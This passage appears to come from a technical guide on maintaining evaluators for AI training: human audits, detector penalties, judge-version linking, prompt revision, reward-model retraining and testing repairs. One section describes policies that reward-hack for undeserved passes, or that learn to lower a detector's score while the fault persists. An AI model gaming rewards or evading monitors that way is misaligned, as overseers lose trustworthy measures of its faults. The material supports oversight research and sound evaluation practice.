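Random human audits don't rely on an evaluator to pick out suspicious answers. They work better at unpredictable times, because nobody can prepare for them. However, they can miss rare faults. If raters find no serious faults in 300 random answers, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At four minutes per answer, that audit would take one rater 20 hours.

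After a failed audit, a team may be tempted to adjust the model and try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten attempts is about 40%, even with new questions each time. The team can keep the total chance to at most 5% by setting the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them, which makes the standard for each attempt stricter.

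The same problem affects measurements that never enter the reward, such as accuracy on a hidden set of questions with known answers, or the share of customers who write again about the same issue. If the company restarts training until such a measurement looks good, it is selecting on that measurement. When a measurement reveals a fault, the company should look for the cause in the data or the reward, fix it there, and confirm the repair with new human labels.

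### Adding a detector to the reward

A team with a detector for a known fault has to decide whether to penalise the policy when the detector finds that fault.

The argument for using the detector in training is that the policy may otherwise learn to seek undeserved passes. In the company's example, an undeserved pass that nobody penalises earns a reward of 3, while honest work earns 1.05. With a detector that catches 90% of every kind of undeserved pass, such a pass earns 0.30 on average. If the company refused to use the detector, it would be training a policy it expects to be faulty just to keep a good measure of the fault.

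The argument against penalizing flagged answers in training is that this rewards the policy for not triggering the detector, even if the fault remains. Suppose 10% of answers are faulty before training and the detector catches 90% of them, so it flags 9% of all answers. After training, it flags 1%. The detector may be as good as before, with only about 1.1% of answers now faulty. Or 10% of answers may still be faulty, with the detector now catching only a tenth of them. Having humans label a random sample of 200 answers would help distinguish these cases, because the sample would contain about two faulty answers in the first case and 20 in the second.

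*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a detector's score fell while the behaviour continued. The result depended on the strength of the detector, the strength of the penalty and how much training restrained changes to the policy, and one set of experiments produced both honest and dishonest outcomes. A heavier penalty therefore makes the behaviour less rewarding when the detector catches it, but it also increases the reward for any change that lowers the detector's score.

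Training doesn't always make a policy harder to check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to keep their written reasoning informative to a separate monitor, which looked for code that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. Under some settings, the monitor caught a larger share of these cases but also raised substantially more false alarms. The training aimed to make the monitor more useful, whereas an ordinary penalty only rewards a lower score.

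Much of the disagreement is about whether the team has another way to measure the fault. If people can reliably recognise it in a random sample, the team loses little by putting the detector in the reward, as long as it stops citing that detector's score as evidence of success. If the detector is the only way to see the fault, penalising what it flags could leave the team unable to tell whether the fault remains, so it is safer to keep the detector out of the reward and use it to find the training data or reward error causing the fault. A team with two detectors can penalise on one and keep the other for measurement, but only after checking how often the second catches what the first misses.

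## Recalibrating, retraining or replacing an evaluator

The cheapest repair changes only how a team reads the scores. The most expensive one discards a reward signal and the model trained on it. Which one the team needs depends on the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|
| All scores moved by a similar amount and kept their order | Adjust the scale |
| The judge misreads a criterion or rewards an irrelevant feature | Revise its prompt or the criteria |
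| A new judge version ranks answers very differently, or gives most of them the same score | Keep the old version or choose another |
| The reward model agrees less with people on the policy's new answers | Label current answers and retrain it |
| The raters drifted | Retrain the raters, then relabel or adjust the affected answers |
| A reward signal taught the policy a fault | Remove the signal and return to an earlier checkpoint |
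| The answers got worse, or the change is within normal noise | Leave the evaluator alone |

Some of these repairs don't undo the damage already done. Retraining the raters protects only future labels, so a reward model trained on labels from the period of drift still has to be retrained. Removing a reward signal stops it from strengthening a habit, but the policy keeps the habit it has already learned. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models, for example, persisted after the signal that had encouraged it was gone. The team also has to filter the faulty model's outputs out of any data used to train later models.

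Leaving the evaluator alone is often the right choice. If the model's answers got worse, the lower scores are correct, and recalibrating until the average recovers would hide the decline. A stable error may not matter if the team uses the evaluator only to choose between checkpoints.

Correcting a very small gap can make the scores less accurate. With 200 labels, the software company's estimate of its average gap has a standard error of 0.014. If the true gap is 0.01, subtracting the estimate replaces an error of 0.01 with a typical error of 0.014. Every repair also means that scores from before and after it are no longer directly comparable. Netflix did not change its judges during its five-week test because there were no alerts.

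### Linking two judge versions

When a team replaces a judge, it can put the new scores on the old scale by having both versions score the same answers. This is called linking. The simplest method adds the difference between the two averages to every new score. Linear linking also matches the spread:

score on the old scale = old mean + (old standard deviation / new standard deviation) × (new score − new mean)

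Suppose the old judge gives the shared answers a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the new judge gives them 0.64 and 0.12. A new score of 0.70 then becomes

0.70 + (0.15 / 0.12) × (0.70 − 0.64) = 0.775

Adding only the difference in means would give 0.76. The two methods differ more for scores further from the average. For example, adding the difference raises a new score of 0.40 to 0.46, while linear linking leaves it at 0.40.

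A third method, equipercentile linking, converts each new score to the old score with the same rank. If 80% of the shared answers score below 0.74 with the new judge and 80% score below 0.83 with the old one, a new score of 0.74 becomes 0.83. This method can fit a curved relationship between the two judges' scores, but it needs more data.

Sunkavalli compared the three methods for putting LLM judges on a human scale, fitting each conversion on 100 of the Brazilian essays and testing it on 400 others. On the 1,000-point scale, the typical error (root mean square) was 191 points without any conversion, 160 after adding the difference in means, 154 with linear linking and 178 with equipercentile linking, which overfitted. It is unclear from these data whether linear linking is better than adding the difference in means. Adding a difference estimated from only ten essays reduced the error to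 167, which was most of the improvement.

Sunkavalli also applied this to the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. On average, calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline almost exactly. In any single use, though, the correction could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

The software company would face a similar margin. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.8, linking on 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.01 for an average answer and 0.02 for one that scores two standard deviations higher. These errors accumulate when a team links version 2 to version 1, version 3 to version 2, and so on. After four links, the standard error for an average answer has doubled to about 0.02.

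Linking also preserves the old judge's faults. If the old judge scored everything 0.05 too high, the linked scores will also be 0.05 too high. The company therefore needs one conversion to the old judge's scale, to continue its charts, and another to human labels, to estimate quality.

### Why linking doesn't restore single scores

Two sets of scores can have the same mean and standard deviation but differ on every answer. For example, the old judge might give three answers 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, while the linked scores for those answers are 0.85, 0.55 and 0.70.

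Real judges agree more than that, but considerable differences remain. With a correlation of 0.8 and matched standard deviations of 0.15, the difference between an answer's two scores has a standard deviation of

0.15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.095

so about a third of the answers differ by more than 0.095. These differences largely cancel in an average of 2,000 answers, but they matter to anyone whose answer is close to a pass mark. In Sunkavalli's study, with a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays should have passed but failed under the harshest of the cheap judges. Calibration cut these wrong fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

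Zhang and Yang found that no linear conversion could make individual scores from the old and new versions of a judge agree. Even when they fitted the conversion on their whole pool of 220 research proposals, it removed less than 8% of the variation in the gaps between versions, for both Qwen and Gemma. Fitting on 24 anchors was worse, and for Gemma it made even the average gap many times larger. The old Gemma judge had given those anchors nearly the same score, so the scores varied too little to estimate the slope.

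They propose checking a new judge on anchors before using it, which takes about 200 calls. The checks come in this order:

1. If more than half of the anchors get the same score, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If the old and new versions rank the anchors less consistently than either version does when it scores them twice, rescore the old answers with the new judge or keep the old judge.
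3. If the versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark, recalibrate.

The order is sensible because recalibration can't repair a judge that gives almost everything the same score. But Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention, after seeing some of their data. The line between the last two cases is also not sharp. They treat the Qwen change as mainly a shift in the average, yet on the larger pool its rankings also changed by more than the variation between repeated scorings could explain.

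They then froze the rule and applied it to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where it recommended recalibration. Without recalibration, the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal met the pass mark for 33% of the larger pool. Recalibration reduced this to 19%, which is still too high for decisions about individual proposals.

A team should not compare old and new results if the standard changed, the rankings changed substantially, or the two judges scored no answers in common. It also shouldn't convert scores outside the range of the answers both judges scored. If the old judge is still available, it can score the current answers. Otherwise, the new judge can rescore old answers that were stored. If neither is possible, the team should start a new series and mark the break on its charts.

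### Revising the judge's prompt

If a judge applies a criterion incorrectly, the team can clarify the criterion or add examples. Even a small change in wording can have a large effect. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Mistral judge gave nearly every proposal the same score. A paraphrase raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the old version's. Changing the temperature did not help.

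A revision can also seem to work for the wrong reason. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new judges identical facts about each proposal to test whether differences in their knowledge caused them to disagree. The facts barely reduced the disagreement, and irrelevant facts in the same format reduced it slightly more. A team that adds background information to a prompt should therefore also test an irrelevant passage of similar length.

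Netflix automates part of the revision, as Kong and colleagues describe. A language model reads the judge's mistakes and proposes new wording for one criterion at a time. Correctly failing an explanation still counts as a mistake if the judge's reason differs from the human rater's, because the judge's reason becomes the instruction for rewriting the explanation. On one of the three criteria, a version of the method that looked only at pass-or-fail errors made the judge much worse at catching bad explanations in every round. The procedure therefore kept the original wording, since it always returns the version with the best validation score.

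Kleinkop and colleagues studied repeated revisions to a judge's prompt in PromptOps, their framework for deciding when to update the prompt, which examples to use and which method should rewrite it. They tested it on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations. GPT-5.4 nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4 judged each turn on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far these scores were from the human scores on average.

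The study included five methods for revising the judge. GEPA has a language model reflect on the judge's errors and rewrite the prompt. SIMBA adds rules or worked examples. Rubric Synthesis writes 12 new scoring rubrics and keeps the best, unless the current one does better. The other two search for a good set of worked examples, one by simulated annealing and the other by using a statistical model to predict which sets are promising. Some setups ran several methods in sequence.

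Updates came after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream. The table shows how much lower the judge's error was than with a prompt that nobody updated, for one of three kinds of stream:

| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after | After the next update | End of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
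| GPT, GEPA then example search | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma, SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

A negative figure means the updated prompt did worse than the original. By the end, all 12 setups in this part of the study again did better than the original prompt, but most by a smaller margin than earlier.

On another kind of stream, the update after turn 265 helped some setups but made others worse. With Rubric Synthesis, the GPT judge's error was 78% above the original prompt's just after the change and 106% above it after the update. The choice of data may explain this. By default, each update learned from the turns since the last update and chose between candidate prompts using the batch before that. The update after turn 265 therefore learned from a batch that was half from before the change and half from after it, but chose a prompt using only turns from before the change. A team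 that knows when the change happened should choose the new prompt using examples from after it.

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried updating when the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold. They tested this only with the GPT judge, two methods and one kind of stream:

| Update rule | Error with GEPA | Error with Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
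| 20 turns, threshold 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50 turns, threshold 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 50 turns, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The paper also gives GEPA's error on the fixed schedule as 0.55, which would make the slower rules hardly better than the schedule. The most sensitive rule did best, but it also updated most often. Its threshold was below the average error of every setup, so it probably triggered many updates when nothing had changed. The experiment can't separate the benefit of good timing from that of more updates.

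More computation didn't reliably reduce error. One SIMBA setup for Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens per stream, or roughly 37,000 for each turn it judged, and reached an error of 0.50. A larger setup used 26.3 million tokens and did no better. Only two setups, both using Rubric Synthesis, used computation efficiently for both judges.

These results also depend on the judge receiving an accurate human score immediately after every turn, which a real team would not have. The software company labels 200 out of 2,000 answers and may wait days for the results. The starting prompt also covered only bias, although the benchmark includes toxicity and personalisation, so some of the improvement may come from fixing an incomplete prompt.

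### Retraining a reward model on current answers

A reward model that is wrong about answers missing from its training data needs new human comparisons of answers from the current policy, because a new prompt can't fix it. In an extreme example from video generation, reported in *CoRe* (2026), the score from a fixed reward model rose from 0.40 to 0.86 while the videos lost detail. *CoRe* proposes continually refitting the reward model on the generator's latest samples.

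Companies have collected comparisons in rounds for years. In 2022, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), this was meant to fix poor calibration at high scores, where there had been too little data. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta also collected new comparisons with the latest chat model before each round of training.

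Wolf and colleagues tested how to combine comparisons from different rounds. They trained a small policy with 410 million parameters in four successive rounds, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts each time. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or sampling a fixed number from each round. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

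Keeping old comparisons in the training data can prevent a policy from returning to an old fault. If the first policy wrote vague answers and the second wrote overlong ones, a reward model trained only on the second policy's answers may no longer penalise vagueness. But in the experiment, keeping all the comparisons also meant training on four times as much data by the last round, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from quantity.

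The choice of pairs matters too. A comparison in which raters would pick the same answer 99% of the time provides about 25 times less information about the difference in reward than one between two equally good answers. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good answer and two equally bad ones. An existing algorithm favours the bad answers because its estimate of how they compare with the good one is uncertain. It then keeps comparing the bad answers with each other, which never resolves that uncertainty. If the highest possible reward is ten times the strength of the KL penalty, there is at least a 16% chance that the algorithm stays stuck for about 11,000 rounds.

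Always comparing new answers with answers from a fixed old policy has the opposite problem, since the new answer may win nearly every time. Li and Yan recommend comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only for a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

### Updating after every batch

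Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules for collecting feedback. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the feedback came in batches of 64 choices:

- Offline: collect all the choices on the starting policy's answers, train the reward model, then train the policy.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, retrain the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the data so far, then collect new choices with the new policy.
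- Online: adjust both models after every batch.
- Information-directed: do the same, but ask about the pair of answers that the reward model is least certain about.

In the last schedule, the reward model has 100 small extra networks that each predict the probability that one answer will be chosen over another. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the algorithm selects the pair with the largest variance in those predictions. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero because they agree. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is right.

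The information-directed schedule needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Updating after every batch had previously caused performance to collapse partway through the run. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing the training signal for an answer from p − ½ to p − ½ + ε, where p is the predicted chance that the answer beats the other one in its pair and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, the two answers' signals add up to zero, so training discourages one as much as it encourages the other. Adding ε shifts the balance towards encouragement. The researchers show that this works but don't establish why.

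Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices would match a billion choices collected offline. The prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested, so the tenfold saving is much better supported than the thousandfold one.

Even the tenfold saving may not hold with human raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices and also judged the final policies, so any bias in it would have counted as quality. Its standard also stayed constant, without human fatigue, so rater drift between batches could not affect a fast schedule.

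Pairs chosen for their uncertainty are good for training, but they aren't a random sample, so they are poor for monitoring. The software company would still need its weekly labels to estimate average quality, and it would need to check for drift before each update, which is hard when an update follows every 64 choices. With periodic retraining, the model learns more slowly, but the company has time for these checks. Some methods reduce the need for labels by training the reward model against a policy optimized to exploit it. Wang and colleagues describe one that doesn't require new human labels at every step. Such training can make known preferences harder to exploit, but it can't show what people think of a new kind of answer.

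### Changing the reward during a run

Retraining a reward model shifts the arbitrary zero point of its rewards. To compare the new rewards with the old ones, the team can store a few answers from the starting policy for each prompt and subtract their average reward under each model. Suppose the old model gives the stored answers to a billing question an average reward of 1.2 and the current answer 2.0, while the new model gives them −3.8 and −2.9. The current answer's raw reward fell by 4.9, but its advantage over the stored answers grew slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9.

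Shifting every reward for a prompt by the same amount doesn't, in theory, change which policy is best, but it can disrupt training. Many algorithms use a second network to predict the reward, then encourage answers that score above the prediction. If that network still predicts about 2 and the new rewards are around −3, every answer initially scores below the prediction, and the updates may make good and bad answers alike less likely. Shifting the new rewards back to the old zero point, or retraining the prediction network before continuing, avoids this.

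The scale of the rewards can change as well. If the new reward model produces differences twice as large, the same KL penalty is half as strong relative to the reward, so the policy may move much further from its starting point. The team should compare the spread of rewards on the stored answers and adjust the KL coefficient β if necessary. Scale matters much less in algorithms that divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers.

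The team must also decide whether to continue training the current policy, which may have learned behaviours that the new reward model seldom scores or penalises only weakly. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice, although it limits how far the policy can improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. If the old reward model caused a serious fault, the team should restart from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared.

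### Testing a repair before using it

The labels that raised an alarm are useful for finding the cause, but they tend to overestimate the correction needed. On the software company's Shewhart chart, the average gap is normally 0.02 and an alarm goes off above 0.062. If the true gap rises to 0.04, most weeks stay below the limit, and the weeks that cross it show an average gap of 0.068. If the company used such a week to correct the judge, it would subtract 0.048 on average when the real change was 0.02, making the judge 0.028 too strict. After a false alarm, it would make an unchanged judge about 0.046 too strict.

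Testing the correction on those labels would not reveal the mistake, because the correction makes the gap match them. The company needs one new set of labels to fit the correction and another to test it.

The company should also decide in advance how large a remaining error it can accept. Finding no significant gap isn't enough, since a small sample can easily miss a large gap. Suppose the company requires the 90% confidence interval for the average gap to lie entirely between −0.03 and 0.03. A perfectly corrected judge passes 82% of the time with 400 labels but only 37% of the time with 200, so with 200 labels the company would reject many good repairs.

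Next, the new evaluator should score the old failure cases and a sample of answers that the old evaluator got right. If the old evaluator was wrong about 10% of answers and the new one fixes three quarters of those errors, accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. But if the new one also gets 5% of the previously correct answers wrong, it loses 4.5 points, and the net gain is only 3. The old evaluator should rescore the failure cases too, because some of its mistakes were probably noise and it may get those right the second time.

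The full set of bias tests comes next, followed by a parallel run in which both evaluators score the same live answers for, say, two weeks, while only the old one affects decisions. The most useful answers to label are those on which the evaluators disagree. If they give different verdicts on 120 of 2,000 answers, people can label all 120, whereas a random sample of 120 answers would contain only about seven disagreements. If the new evaluator is right on 75 of the 120 and the old one on 45, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the new evaluator is more accurate by 30/2,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

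A policy may still exploit a reward model that is highly accurate on stored answers, so the reward model needs one more test. The team can briefly train a policy with the new reward model and have people compare its answers with those of a policy trained for the same length of time with the old one. People should also label the highest-reward answers separately.

The decision record should include the diagnosis, both versions of the evaluator, the labels used for fitting and testing, the limits set in advance, the results, any linking formula, and who approved the change. Someone reading a chart a year later can then see which scores are comparable. The record should also include any tests the repair failed, because repeated attempts on the same test labels would eventually produce a pass by luck.

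Finally, the team needs to be able to restore the previous evaluator. Netflix keeps its previous set of criteria for this purpose. If another company hosts the judge, saving the prompt is not enough, because the provider may withdraw the model. A judge whose weights the team stores is a safer fallback. For a reward model, the team must also save the policy from just before the switch, because restoring the old reward model doesn't undo the training done under the new one.
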